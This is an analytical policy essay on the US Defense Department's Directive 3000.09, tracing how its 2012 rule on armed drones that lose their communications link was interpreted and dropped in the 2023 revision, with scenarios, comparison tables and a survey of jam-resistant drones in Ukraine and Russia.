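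Recent losses show that these aircraft are vulnerable even when crews are flying them. Roughly 40 Reapers have crashed since the United States increased hostilities with Iran in 2025, most of them shot down by enemy fire over Iran or Africa, according to White (2026), who cites the Aviation Safety Network. The Air Force has just over 200 Reapers. The crash count doesn't show how many aircraft had lost contact beforehand, but it suggests that a slow drone flying a fixed route through defended airspace would have a poor chance of surviving.

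### Did any drone attack after losing its link?

None of the accounts of these incidents reports that a drone fired a weapon after losing its link. The only missile reported fired came from the F-15E. At least six of the aircraft were armed: the Reaper, the four vanished Predators and another Predator that crashed in April 2009 with one Hellfire aboard. That last aircraft also failed to return to its base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009), but searchers recovered its wreckage.

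This is limited evidence that no such attack has happened. Nobody found the four vanished Predators, so nobody could check whether their missiles were still attached. Accident records list damaged aircraft, so they might also omit a drone that attacked the wrong people and then flew home. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014), a reprint from the Post's investigation, states that no one had died in a drone accident, but this too concerns crashes, not airstrikes.

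The absence of attacks is also unsurprising, because these aircraft launch missiles only on command from the ground. A Predator or Reaper could ignore its stored route and cross a border, but it would still have no means of choosing a target. The record is therefore of little use in judging newer attack drones that can continue an attack without a link, because their onboard software can do part of the work a Predator's crew did.

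## What did the 2012 directive require after a loss of communications?

The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting new targets on its own when its communications failed or deteriorated. The weapon could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had already selected. This *lost-communications clause* is a single sentence in paragraph 4.c.(1).

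The clause mattered mainly for drones with software that could choose a target and attack it. It required little of a Predator or Reaper, which launches its missiles only on command from the ground.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

In paragraph 4.c.(1), the Department of Defense allowed semi-autonomous weapons to use lethal or non-lethal force, either kinetic (such as a missile) or non-kinetic (such as electronic jamming). The lost-communications clause in the same paragraph limited that permission.

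The limit applied to weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms". The glossary defines an unmanned platform as any air, land, surface, underwater or space platform without its operator physically aboard. The limit therefore covered weapons on an armed robot boat or a Reaper, but not a homing missile on a crewed fighter. It is less clear whether it covered a loitering munition that a soldier launches from a tube. Such a munition has no operator aboard, which fits the definition of an unmanned platform, but the directive's paragraph lists platforms and munitions separately.

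The 2012 directive had no matching sentence for operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Without senior review, it allowed them only to defend crewed installations and crewed platforms. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that people on the spot could shut down such a weapon by hand if it malfunctioned. They did not need a radio link, whereas an armed drone's only operator could be on another continent.

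The clause applied to "degraded or lost communications", whatever the cause. The directive did not define "degraded", but the word would presumably cover a link that carries short commands but no video. An operator could still select a target over such a link, but the clause barred the weapon from selecting one itself.

That distinction matters because selecting a target takes very little data. In Scharre's *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons, Bradford Tousley of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA expected jamming to be patchy and wanted at least a low data rate to keep a person involved. An operator who received one still image and sent back one confirmation would have selected a target. The directive also required "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a single image may or may not allow.

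By using the words "must be designed such that", the directive put the duty on the people who build and buy the weapon. It also required testers to check, after software changes, for new operating states and for changes in how the weapon moves between states. Losing the link is plausibly one such transition, so those tests should have caught an update that changed what the weapon did after losing it. Commanders in the field needed specific approval to modify a weapon to operate outside paragraph 4.c.

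The clause barred the weapon from choosing a new target and attacking it, but not from tracking one. A drone that lost its link could still follow an unfamiliar truck with its camera, record the truck's route and show the operator the recording later.

The operator had to have selected "individual targets or specific target groups" before the link was lost. The 2012 glossary did not define a specific target group, and Scharre later wrote that the term had caused considerable confusion. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), written with a Harvard law clinic, described semi-autonomous weapons as engaging "specific targets or types of targets" that an operator had selected. If selecting a type had been enough, an operator could have selected "tanks" before losing the link, and the clause would have barred very little.

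Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, gave Scharre an example closer to the directive's wording, in which US forces detect a Russian battalion tactical group and fire a missile at its area from 150 nautical miles away. The missile then selects a tank, an artillery piece or an infantry fighting vehicle to hit. Losing the link would not change what the missile was allowed to hit if the operator had selected that particular battalion. But if the operator had selected only the area, it is doubtful that anyone chose a specific target group.

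Finally, an "authorized human operator" must have "previously selected" the target. The directive did not define "authorized", but the word presumably excludes an enemy who has taken over the link. "Previously" could mean before the communications trouble began or before the weapon attacked. The two readings have the same effect if communications are lost completely, because no later selection can reach the weapon. The second reading makes more sense if the link is only degraded, because the first would prevent an operator with a poor but usable connection from choosing a new target.

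The clause partly repeated the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which was already "intended to only engage" targets that an operator had selected. But a manufacturer might have described a drone as semi-autonomous because an operator normally chose its targets, even though its software would choose them when communications were jammed. Such a drone arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon anyway, and the clause made it much harder to argue that it didn't.

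### Vehicle A and vehicle B

Suppose a drone, unlike a Reaper, has software that can finish an attack by itself. Its operator selects vehicle A for attack, the link fails, and vehicle B drives into view.

| After the link fails | What the clause allowed |
|---|---|
| A stays in view | An attack on A |
| B appears, and nobody has selected it | Tracking B, but no attack |
| B belongs to a particular convoy that the operator selected | An attack on B |
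| A disappears, and the drone finds it again | An attack on A |
| A disappears, and a similar vehicle appears | No attack on the similar vehicle |

The clause permitted the attack on A but did not require it. Designers could have made the drone hold its fire after any loss of contact, and the rules of engagement or the law of war might still have forbidden the attack. The clause barred the drone from attacking B, even if B was a more valuable target.

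The last two cases are difficult because the drone may not be able to tell them apart. Suppose A is a white pickup truck that enters a tunnel, and a white pickup comes out a minute later. If the software can recognize only white pickups in general, it cannot determine whether this one is A, and the drone could attack a vehicle that nobody selected. The clause set no time limit on the operator's selection, so the drone could keep looking for A. The directive also set no minimum confidence for identifying a vehicle as A.

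Tactics that keep other vehicles out of the view of a "fire and forget" missile's seeker can also fail when a driver joins heavy traffic. A cautious designer would therefore have the drone end the attack whenever it lost sight of A, even briefly, even though this would let some real targets escape.

The clause concerned how the weapon was designed, so a drone that aimed at one target but hit another because of a tracking error would not necessarily have violated it. The strike would still have been an unintended engagement.

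In a public talk about his book *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) described a similar choice for a future stealth drone under jamming. It could fly home, take pictures, attack targets that people had planned in advance, as a cruise missile does, or attack new "targets of opportunity". His example of a target of opportunity was a mobile missile launcher in North Korea, which is valuable partly because nobody can know beforehand where it will be. Vehicle A resembles a planned target, and vehicle B resembles a target of opportunity.

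For a semi-autonomous weapon, the clause ruled out only the last of those options. Six years after he led the drafting of the directive, Scharre still presented the matter as one for militaries to settle. This is less surprising given that the directive also provided a way to seek approval for a weapon that did not meet the clause.

### When time runs out and nobody can answer

A separate rule, in paragraph 4.a.(1)(b), required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without a working link, to complete an attack within a time consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that could not do so had to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input before continuing".

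Suppose the operator selects vehicle A at 10:00, intending the drone to attack within ten minutes, and the link fails at 10:03. The drone may still attack if it gets a clear shot at 10:06. If A stays in a tunnel until 10:15, the ten minutes have passed, and the drone must stop or ask the operator before continuing.

The 2012 text required a drone to "seek" human input, which it cannot receive without a link. The sensible reading is that the drone must end the attack if its request goes unanswered. A designer might argue that transmitting the request is enough and the drone can then continue, but that would make the rule pointless when a person's answer mattered most. The 2023 edition made the requirement clearer by changing "seek" to "obtain".

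To follow the rule, the drone needs a time limit. The directive set no number of minutes, and the operator cannot send one after the link has failed, so someone has to load the limit beforehand, just as a Reaper pilot has to store a route home. If the operator intended ten minutes but the software allows an hour, the drone could attack A at 10:45 without malfunctioning and still break the rule.

The directive also did not define what "terminate" means for the aircraft. A reusable drone can fly away with its weapons, but a loitering munition that has broken off its attack may be unable to land. Its designers must therefore decide whether it circles until its battery runs down, destroys itself in the air or dives into empty ground.

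### A firm duty or a condition for approval?

The clause's legal force depends on the surrounding paragraphs. Under paragraph 4.c, three classes of weapon went through ordinary procurement: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defensive weapons, and autonomous weapons that used only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Paragraph 4.d required senior review for everything else. In 2012 the reviewers were the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Scharre compares the arrangement to traffic lights, with green for the three familiar classes, yellow for any new use of autonomy, and no red light.

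On one reading, the clause was a firm duty that prohibited a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed. The wording gives this reading some support, since such weapons "must be designed" in a certain way, whereas paragraph 4.d concerns how people intend to *use* a weapon. If the duty was firm, the three reviewers could not have approved the drone, and the department would have had to amend the directive first.

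The other answer is that the clause was a condition for ordinary approval, so a drone that didn't meet it went to senior review. This fits the directive's structure better, because paragraph 4.d expressly covered semi-autonomous weapons that fell outside paragraph 4.c.(1). Paragraph 4.c.(1) allowed semi-autonomous weapons to use every kind of force, so the lost-communications clause was the only limit in it that they could break. If breaking the clause could not lead to a review, the drafters had little reason to mention semi-autonomous weapons in 4.d.

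The directive may have included semi-autonomous weapons in its senior-review rule only for completeness, since a drone that chose its own targets under jamming would arguably count as an autonomous weapon. But a lethal autonomous weapon of that kind also needed review by three senior officials, so the drone would have needed it under either classification. The lost-communications clause is best read as a condition for ordinary procurement, because the three officials could still approve a drone that didn't meet it.

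The clause would not have applied to an approved autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would have been meant to select targets without an operator, whether or not it had a link. The reviewers would have considered, among other things, whether the design allowed appropriate human judgment, whether it met the stop-or-ask rule and how the developers planned to test it against an adversary.

In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 11 requirements across the two stages of review and wrote that no part of the department had tried to meet them. Frank Kendall, who as acquisition chief was one of the three reviewers, had earlier told Scharre that no weapon had been autonomous enough to trigger a review. No known case therefore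 shows how the reviewers would have applied the clause.

The 2012 waiver for "urgent military operational need" applied to every requirement for senior review except the legal review. Scharre calls this an "escape clause" from the whole approval process. Human Rights Watch objected that nobody had defined an urgent need and that a weapon might reach the field without important tests.

The 2012 wording named all three reviewers as those who could request the waiver, which suggests that all three had to agree. If so, a waiver would have saved time and testing, but the services could not have used it to get around a reluctant reviewer.

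The waiver applied only to the review requirements in Enclosure 3, an attachment to the directive. If the lost-communications clause was a firm duty, the waiver could not remove it. If it was a condition for ordinary approval, the deputy secretary could have let the services field a drone that chose its own targets under jamming, with a legal review but without the usual tests. The stop-or-ask rule was harder to waive because it appeared in the main text as well as in Enclosure 3.

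### Why the drafters included the clause

Scharre led the group that drafted the directive and has written and spoken about it several times since. His description of the policy in *Army of None* explains the three approved classes and the review process, but not the reason for the lost-communications clause. Neither his 2023 annotations nor Kendall's and Work's remarks to him about autonomous weapons give that reason.

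The directive gave no explicit reason for the clause. The closest it came was its general aim of preventing unintended engagements and its list of possible failures, which included jamming and "communications degradation". A drone that began choosing targets because its link had failed might attack the wrong people, and the clause was an obvious way to prevent that.

Work took a different view in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), reading the whole directive as a description of weapons that existed in 2012. For instance, the permission for non-lethal autonomous weapons described the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a jammer that he said was the department's only autonomous weapon system at the time. By the same logic, the lost-communications clause described the Predator and Reaper, which already depended on a command from the ground. Scharre's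 book gives this reading some support, since it presents the approved classes as uses of autonomy "consistent with existing practices".

Work became deputy secretary two years after Carter signed the directive, so his view is an interpretation, not a drafter's recollection. It also fits the clause imperfectly, because a design requirement covers future weapons as well as existing ones. The drafters may have written down what armed drones already did so that later ones would do the same. Scharre, at least, later saw why militaries might want weapons that can keep attacking without human controllers, and the introduction to his book names jamming as one reason.

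As first published, the 2012 directive would have lapsed on November 21, 2022, unless the Department of Defense reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. Human Rights Watch had counted this expiry provision among the policy's weaknesses. On May 8, 2017, the department removed the provision in what it called an administrative amendment. It did not change the wording of the lost-communications clause, though people sometimes treat the amendment as a new edition. The clause stayed in effect until the 2023 edition cancelled the 2012 directive.

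### Why people mistook the directive for a ban

The directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every lethal attack, though many readers believed it did. Within months, a Human Rights Watch press release, *US* (2013), wrongly stated that the directive "for now" required a human "in-the-loop" for decisions to use lethal force. The organization's longer review called the policy "in effect a moratorium" but acknowledged that senior officials could make exceptions.

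Other early commentators read the directive more carefully. Six days after the signing, Gubrud (2012) noted in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the policy cleared the way for semi-autonomous weapons and did not rule out autonomous ones that killed people. Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012) doubted a press claim that an accountable person would decide on every lethal release, because the directive called only for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

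Senior officers made the same mistake years later. In February 2021, according to CSIS, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said existing policy required a person "within the decision cycle" to authorize an attack. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described a human decision on lethal force against people as "well within our current policies". Breaking Defense, which reported Murray's remarks, called human involvement official policy. Allen replied that neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such a requirement or the phrase "human in the loop".

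Pelini's error could have had practical consequences, because he believed the department had forbidden technology it had approved for his own line of work. The directive exempted from senior review some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles.

Read alone, the lost-communications clause can give the same false impression of a ban, because it requires a human to select targets before an attack. But it covered only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, and only when communications were poor or absent. Scharre told C4ISRNET that the directive set out a process for reviewing weapons but did not settle the department's overall policy on human control. The belief in a ban persisted after the 2023 edition. In May 2025 Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the policy at the Pentagon, listed it first among the myths he set out to correct in War on the Rocks.

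## What happened to the requirement in the 2023 revision?

The Department of Defense dropped the lost-communications clause when it reissued Directive 3000.09 on January 25, 2023, and did not replace it with another rule on lost links. The new edition mentions communications trouble only in its glossary, which lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the possible causes of a weapon's failure.

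Most of the clause's substance survived in another form. If a drone's makers intend it to choose new targets after losing its link, it counts as an autonomous weapon and generally needs senior review. But the directive no longer expressly requires designers to prevent that behavior, which matters most for a drone that would choose new targets by mistake.

### The two editions compared

| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
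|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on a drone that loses communications | Must not select and engage new targets | No specific rule |
| Semi-autonomous weapons exempt from senior review | Those within paragraph 4.c.(1), which included the clause | Those with no mode intended to work autonomously |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or type |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
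| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that weapons meet the requirements | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| What "minimizing" failures means | No definition | Reducing the risk to acceptable levels |
| Supervised autonomous defense exempt from senior review | Defense of crewed bases and platforms | Also defense over a network, and defense of uncrewed vehicles |

### The case that the clause was redundant

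A drone whose software can pick targets once the link is jammed fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if an operator picks every target the rest of the time.

Paragraph 1.2.c of the 2023 edition requires senior review for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they are "without any modes of operation" in which their makers intend them to function autonomously. A drone with a lost-link attack mode therefore needs senior review. Scharre (2023) reads the paragraph the same way in *NOTEWORTHY*, his annotated copy of the new text, and gives the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defense systems as examples of weapons with several modes.

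The 2012 edition probably led to the same result. The clause's place in the directive suggests that it was a condition for ordinary procurement. If so, a drone that did not meet it also needed approval from three senior officials.

The new wording is also broader than the clause. It applies whether or not the link is working, and it covers weapons on crewed aircraft as well as on drones. For example, the clause did not address a drone whose software starts choosing targets whenever its operator has been silent for ten minutes, even if the link is working. Under paragraph 1.2.d.(1), that drone does not qualify for the exemption.

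Under the 2012 edition, nothing in the purchasing process required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. The 2023 edition also requires the under secretary for acquisition to have programs document why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box that officials have to check. For a drone built to resist jamming, for example, the program now has to record that the drone has no autonomous mode.

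Upgrades can also trigger a review. If engineers add a lost-link attack mode to an existing remotely piloted drone, the Department of Defense treats the result as a new autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon that has already passed review may need another if its developers modify it for substantially different enemy countermeasures, which could include heavier jamming.

### What the deletion may have removed

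The argument that something was lost depends on the word "intended". The 2012 clause required designers to prevent a certain behavior, while the 2023 exemption depends on which modes the makers intend the weapon to have, and a drone can behave in ways they did not intend.

Suppose a drone's software finds vehicles, shows them to the operator and waits for an answer before attacking. A programming mistake makes it treat any request left unanswered for 30 seconds as approved. Nobody notices, because operators with a working link always answer in time. Then the link fails, vehicle B drives into view, and after 30 seconds the drone attacks it.

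The makers would have called this drone semi-autonomous in good faith, which would have exempted it from senior review. Under the 2012 edition, the mistake broke a rule written for exactly this situation. An obvious test of compliance was to cut the link, drive an unselected vehicle past the drone and see whether it attacked.

Under the 2023 edition, testers must infer that test from broader requirements. The Department of Defense requires weapons to function as anticipated against enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", and to be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Since the glossary lists jamming as a cause of failure, a competent tester would probably cut the link at some point. But a hurried tester could check only whether the drone flew home, without skipping any test the directive specifically names.

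The deletion removed a modest safeguard against software faults. It was modest because the department still has to look for such faults under its general duties. The definition of an autonomous weapon covers any weapon that "can" select and engage targets by itself, whatever its makers intended, so the faulty drone was an autonomous weapon all along. Someone could argue that this made the clause redundant, but the definition only helps once somebody has found the fault. Until then, the paperwork records what the makers believe about their drone.

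The change is smaller for a drone designed to attack after losing its link. Both editions require senior review of such a drone, but the 2012 edition left some doubt about whether the reviewers could approve it, since they could not if the clause was a firm duty. Under the 2023 edition, they clearly can.

The 2023 revision also made it easier to request a waiver of the review. The 2012 wording suggested that all three reviewers had to ask the deputy secretary together. The new wording lists four officials joined by "or", so Scharre concludes that any one of them can ask. On that reading, a single under secretary could request that a drone with a lost-link attack mode skip both reviews in an urgent case. The waiver does not cover the general requirements for testing and design.

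The test in the 2023 edition's flowchart is whether a weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous weapon, while the test in paragraph 1.2.d.(1) is whether the weapon has any mode intended to be autonomous. If a drone had a lost-link attack mode that standing orders forbade anyone to switch on, an official who used only the flowchart could exempt the drone, while one who read the paragraph would send it to review. The paragraph should take precedence, because the department offers the flowchart only as an aid. The difference matters for drones like Anduril's Altius, which may be capable of more autonomy than their users allow.

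The clause also required an "authorized" operator to have selected the target. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires only an operator, meaning a person who operates a platform or weapon. Taken literally, that would include an enemy who took over the command link. The Department of Defense addresses hijacking separately, by requiring safeguards against "unauthorized parties interfering" with a weapon.

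### What an operator may select before the link fails

The 2023 edition is stricter than the clause was in one respect. Suppose an operator sends a drone into a valley to destroy any tank of a particular model, and the link fails before the drone finds one. Under the 2012 edition, the manufacturer could have argued that the operator had already selected the targets by naming the model, because that edition did not define "specific target group."

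The 2023 glossary rules out that argument because its definition expressly excludes a particular model of tank. The drone in the valley is therefore selecting its own targets and needs senior review as an autonomous weapon. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new edition because it determines how much a weapon can do by itself and still count as semi-autonomous.

The definition still leaves open how narrowly an operator must define a target group. Just Security infers from the definition's repeated use of the word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad, but it finds no clear answer for a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives. It also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm's attack then violated the law of war.

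A lost link makes this problem worse. An operator with a working link can look at each tank and decide whether it belongs to the formation. Without one, the drones have to rely on the original selection, while the area where the tanks might be keeps growing. If the tanks can drive in any direction, that area is roughly:

*search area = π × (speed × time since the last sighting)²*

At 15 miles per hour, tanks last seen 20 minutes ago could be anywhere within five miles, an area of about 79 square miles. After 40 minutes, the radius grows to ten miles and the area to about 314 square miles. Doubling the delay quadruples the area, and a larger area is more likely to contain tanks from another formation. These figures are upper limits for that speed, because tanks mostly keep to passable ground.

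### Limits of time and area

In 2023 the department added a limit on area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the existing limit on time. Human Rights Watch, which criticized much of the revision, called the added constraints a positive development. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

A drone that cannot stay within these limits and has no link to an operator must end the attack. This is the closest thing to a lost-link rule in the 2023 edition, and it applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

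The 2023 edition can prohibit an attack that the old clause would have allowed. Suppose an operator selects vehicle A, intending the drone to attack it only within a certain valley. The link fails, and A drives out of the valley toward a town. The old clause allowed the drone to keep pursuing A because the operator had selected it. The 2023 edition requires the drone to break off at the edge of the valley, even if the time limit has not run out.

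The rule alone does not stop the drone from attacking vehicle B inside the valley. To prevent that attack, the 2023 edition relies on the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A drone that the three officials have approved to find its own targets may attack B without a link, as long as the attack stays within the limits that the commander and operator intended.

Someone has to load the boundary before the link fails, and the drone has to check its own position against it. False GPS signals can therefore move the boundary, just as they can move a drone's route home. The drone would then attack outside the area the commander intended while its instruments showed it inside the boundary.

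### How much confidence is enough?

The 2012 edition called for testing, training and tactics that would "ensure" that weapons met its requirements. The 2023 edition instead asks for measures that "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch also considers it weaker. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2023) counts six uses of the phrase in the new edition and none in the old one. He takes this to mean that designers can expect approval if they methodically check off the requirements.

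There is a reasonable defense of the change, which is that no amount of testing can ensure anything about a complicated weapon. If a drone has a probability *p* of attacking an unselected vehicle each time its link fails, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without doing so is:

*chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ*

A drone that made the mistake once in every 100 link failures would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 tests in a series. After 300 tests without the mistake, testers could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tests without the mistake. Both figures assume that the tests resemble combat, where an enemy may jam the link in a way the testers never tried.

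"Sufficient confidence" describes what testers can achieve more accurately than "ensure" does, but it is only useful if somebody decides how much confidence is sufficient. The directive gives no number, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expects to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

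The Department of Defense also added a sentence to its definition of failure. Under that sentence, minimizing failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not eliminating the risk by building weapons that never attack.

A drone that has lost its link would run the lowest risk of hitting the wrong target if it always held fire. The new sentence makes clear that designers don't have to choose that option. The 2012 clause didn't require it either, but it did not treat any rate of attacks on unselected targets as acceptable. Without that clause, a program manager could argue that a small chance of such an attack under jamming is acceptable for the sake of completing the mission.

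Human Rights Watch objects that some weapons perhaps should never attack, namely those that target people or operate without meaningful human control. This is an argument for prohibiting such weapons, which neither edition of the directive does.

### When the supervisor is somewhere else

The 2023 revision most clearly loosened the rules for operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which the loss-of-communications clause never covered. The 2012 edition had exempted these weapons from senior review only when they defended crewed bases or platforms and people were nearby to shut them down.

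The 2023 edition also exempts supervised weapons that defend a base over a network from another location, and those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, as long as the targets are equipment, not people. Scharre notes that the department could now put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle without special approval. The only supervisor might be many miles away and depend entirely on a link, but the department added no rule on what the weapon should do if that link failed.

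Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* concludes that a weapon may still fire when the network is down, even if the remote operator cannot see what is happening or give orders and nobody is on site. This could save lives if an enemy jammed the network just before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fired in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

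The glossary supports a stricter answer. It requires that operators be able to stop a supervised weapon in time, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and it defines failure to include loss of function caused by jamming or degraded communications. Together, these definitions mean that a remote supervisor must still be able to stop the weapon when the main link is jammed. A weapon that keeps firing with nobody able to stop it would not qualify as supervised, so it would lose the exemption and need senior review.

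This reading fits the text better, but it is not conclusive. A manufacturer could argue that the network is not part of the weapon, so a network outage is not a "weapon system failure". The definition also concerns what the weapon's designers must provide, and they may have provided a stop command that works in most conditions.

Designers could meet the stricter standard by adding a second, independent link or stationing someone near the weapon. They could also make the weapon stop automatically when it no longer receives a regular signal from its supervisor. If it waited ten seconds before treating silence as a lost link and could launch one missile every four seconds, it could launch two or three missiles without supervision before it stopped. A shorter wait would reduce that number, but brief interruptions would switch off the defense more often. An enemy could also switch it off by jamming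 the signal and then attack the undefended base.

Another problem is that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not require the weapon to be responding to a "time-critical or saturation" attack, meaning one too fast or too large for people to handle target by target. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. His example was a robot dog carrying supplies that wanders near enemy tanks and fights them with an autonomous cannon. The rule allows the cannon to target only equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

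If the robot dog lost its link on the way, this kind of supervised weapon might attack tanks without supervision. The 2012 edition would have required senior review before anyone fielded the cannon. Under the 2023 edition, the main protection is the requirement that an operator be able to intervene after a failure, and that protection depends on officials applying the stricter reading.

### How officials explained the revision

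Officials presented the new edition as a modest update. On the day of its release, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the policy, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change". He attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, he also wanted to clarify matters that the first edition had not spelled out and that may have caused confusion. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone's report for the department's own news service, stated that the core of the directive was unchanged.

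Outside readers mostly agreed that the revision made no major change to the policy, but they disagreed about whether that was good. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) found that the update clarified the policy more than it changed its substance, and welcomed the result. Human Rights Watch also found no radical change, but considered this a missed opportunity to prohibit some weapons. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

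Officials appear to have given no public reason for deleting the lost-communications clause. According to Human Rights Watch, they explained several other edits at a briefing for campaigners on January 30, 2023. They said they had replaced "shall" with "will" to follow the department's style guide, and removed a reference to "loss of control" for "technical accuracy". Human Rights Watch reports no explanation for deleting the clause. Its review does not discuss the deletion, and neither do Kahn and Klare.

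Scharre commented on the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, where the clause would have been, but did not mention its deletion. He commented only on the most significant changes, so he may have considered the clause redundant. He may also have overlooked the deletion, since he was annotating the new text, where the clause no longer appeared. These reviewers' silence is therefore weak evidence that the deletion was harmless.

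The drafters may have removed the requirement only because they were reorganizing the text. They turned a paragraph that mixed permissions with duties into a list of weapons exempt from senior review, and a design rule for drones did not fit in that list. They may instead have wanted more freedom to build weapons that can fight under jamming. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports a belief that lethal autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications are degraded or denied, but does not connect this belief with the deletion.

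The drafters were more likely tidying up the text. If they had wanted to free lost-link attack modes from scrutiny, they would have had little reason to add a requirement, in the same paragraph, for senior review of every weapon with an intended autonomous mode.

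## Which newer weapons can keep attacking after their link is jammed?

Several newer drones can finish an attack after jamming cuts the command link if an operator has already locked them onto a target. Evidence that any drone chooses new targets by itself is much weaker. The most detailed claim of this kind is about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition.

Directive 3000.09 does not bind Ukrainian, Russian or Libyan forces, so its definitions show only how the Pentagon would classify a similar weapon of its own. Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, and Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" to mean "unmanned".

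### Four functions that people call autonomy

| What the drone does without a link | What a person has already chosen | Category under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Navigates, even without satellite signals | A route or destination | No effect on the category |
| Follows a locked target | That individual target | Semi-autonomous |
| Finds a selected target again after losing sight of it | That individual target | Unclear |
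| Chooses a new target | At most an area or a type of target | Autonomous |

The US government has told other countries that its definitions depend on the function people use a machine for, not on how sophisticated it is. A $50 computer that chooses a truck to attack is therefore part of an autonomous weapon, while a drone may not be one even if it can navigate across a continent by itself.

To navigate without satellites, a drone can compare its camera's view of the ground with pictures loaded before the flight. It can also measure how features on the ground shift between frames and add up its own movements to estimate its position. Ukraine's long-range drones use such methods to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometers wide along the Russian border, often on routes of more than 1,000 waypoints. Small drones can use a cruder method. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system,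 can hold altitude, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. Navigation alone may be enough to hit a building that a person has chosen, if its coordinates are known.

A drone has to see a locked target to follow it. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch, and the software draws a red square around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone toward it. A semi-autonomous weapon may use this terminal guidance.

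The pilot has to lock onto the target before jamming cuts the link. CSIS reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 meters. Ukrainian target-recognition software used to work from about 300 meters, so pilots had almost no room to lock on before the drone entered the jammed zone. It now works from about one kilometer in combat. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour crosses the last 300 meters in about 11 seconds, so it has to fly without its pilot for roughly that long.

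Choosing a new target starts with much the same software. Automatic target recognition detects an object, classifies it as, say, a tank or a van, and then tracks it. The weapon is semi-autonomous if it shows the tank to an operator and waits for a decision, and autonomous if it attacks without waiting, even though the camera, computer and recognition software may be identical. A module from another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, can lock onto a target from one kilometer away. With open-source autopilot software, it can also carry out a mission to "locate and neutralize targets within a specified zone" without communications, according to CSIS. An operator who loads that mission has chosen a zone, not a specific target group.

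Not all lawyers use "target selection" as the directive does. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the phrase could cover both the operator's choice of a target category and the machine's discovery of a particular vehicle. On that reading, a person always does part of the selecting. That argument is harder to make under the Pentagon's definitions, because choosing a category is not enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous.

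### When the drone loses sight of its target

Smoke, trees or a bridge can break a weapon's lock on a vehicle. To restore it, the software would typically predict where the vehicle should be, search there and compare what it finds with a stored picture of the target.

The 2023 glossary is ambiguous about whether that search is permitted. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets by itself, which seems to permit the search. But the US Department of Defense also treats identifying an individual target as target selection, and software does that when it decides which of three trucks is the right one.

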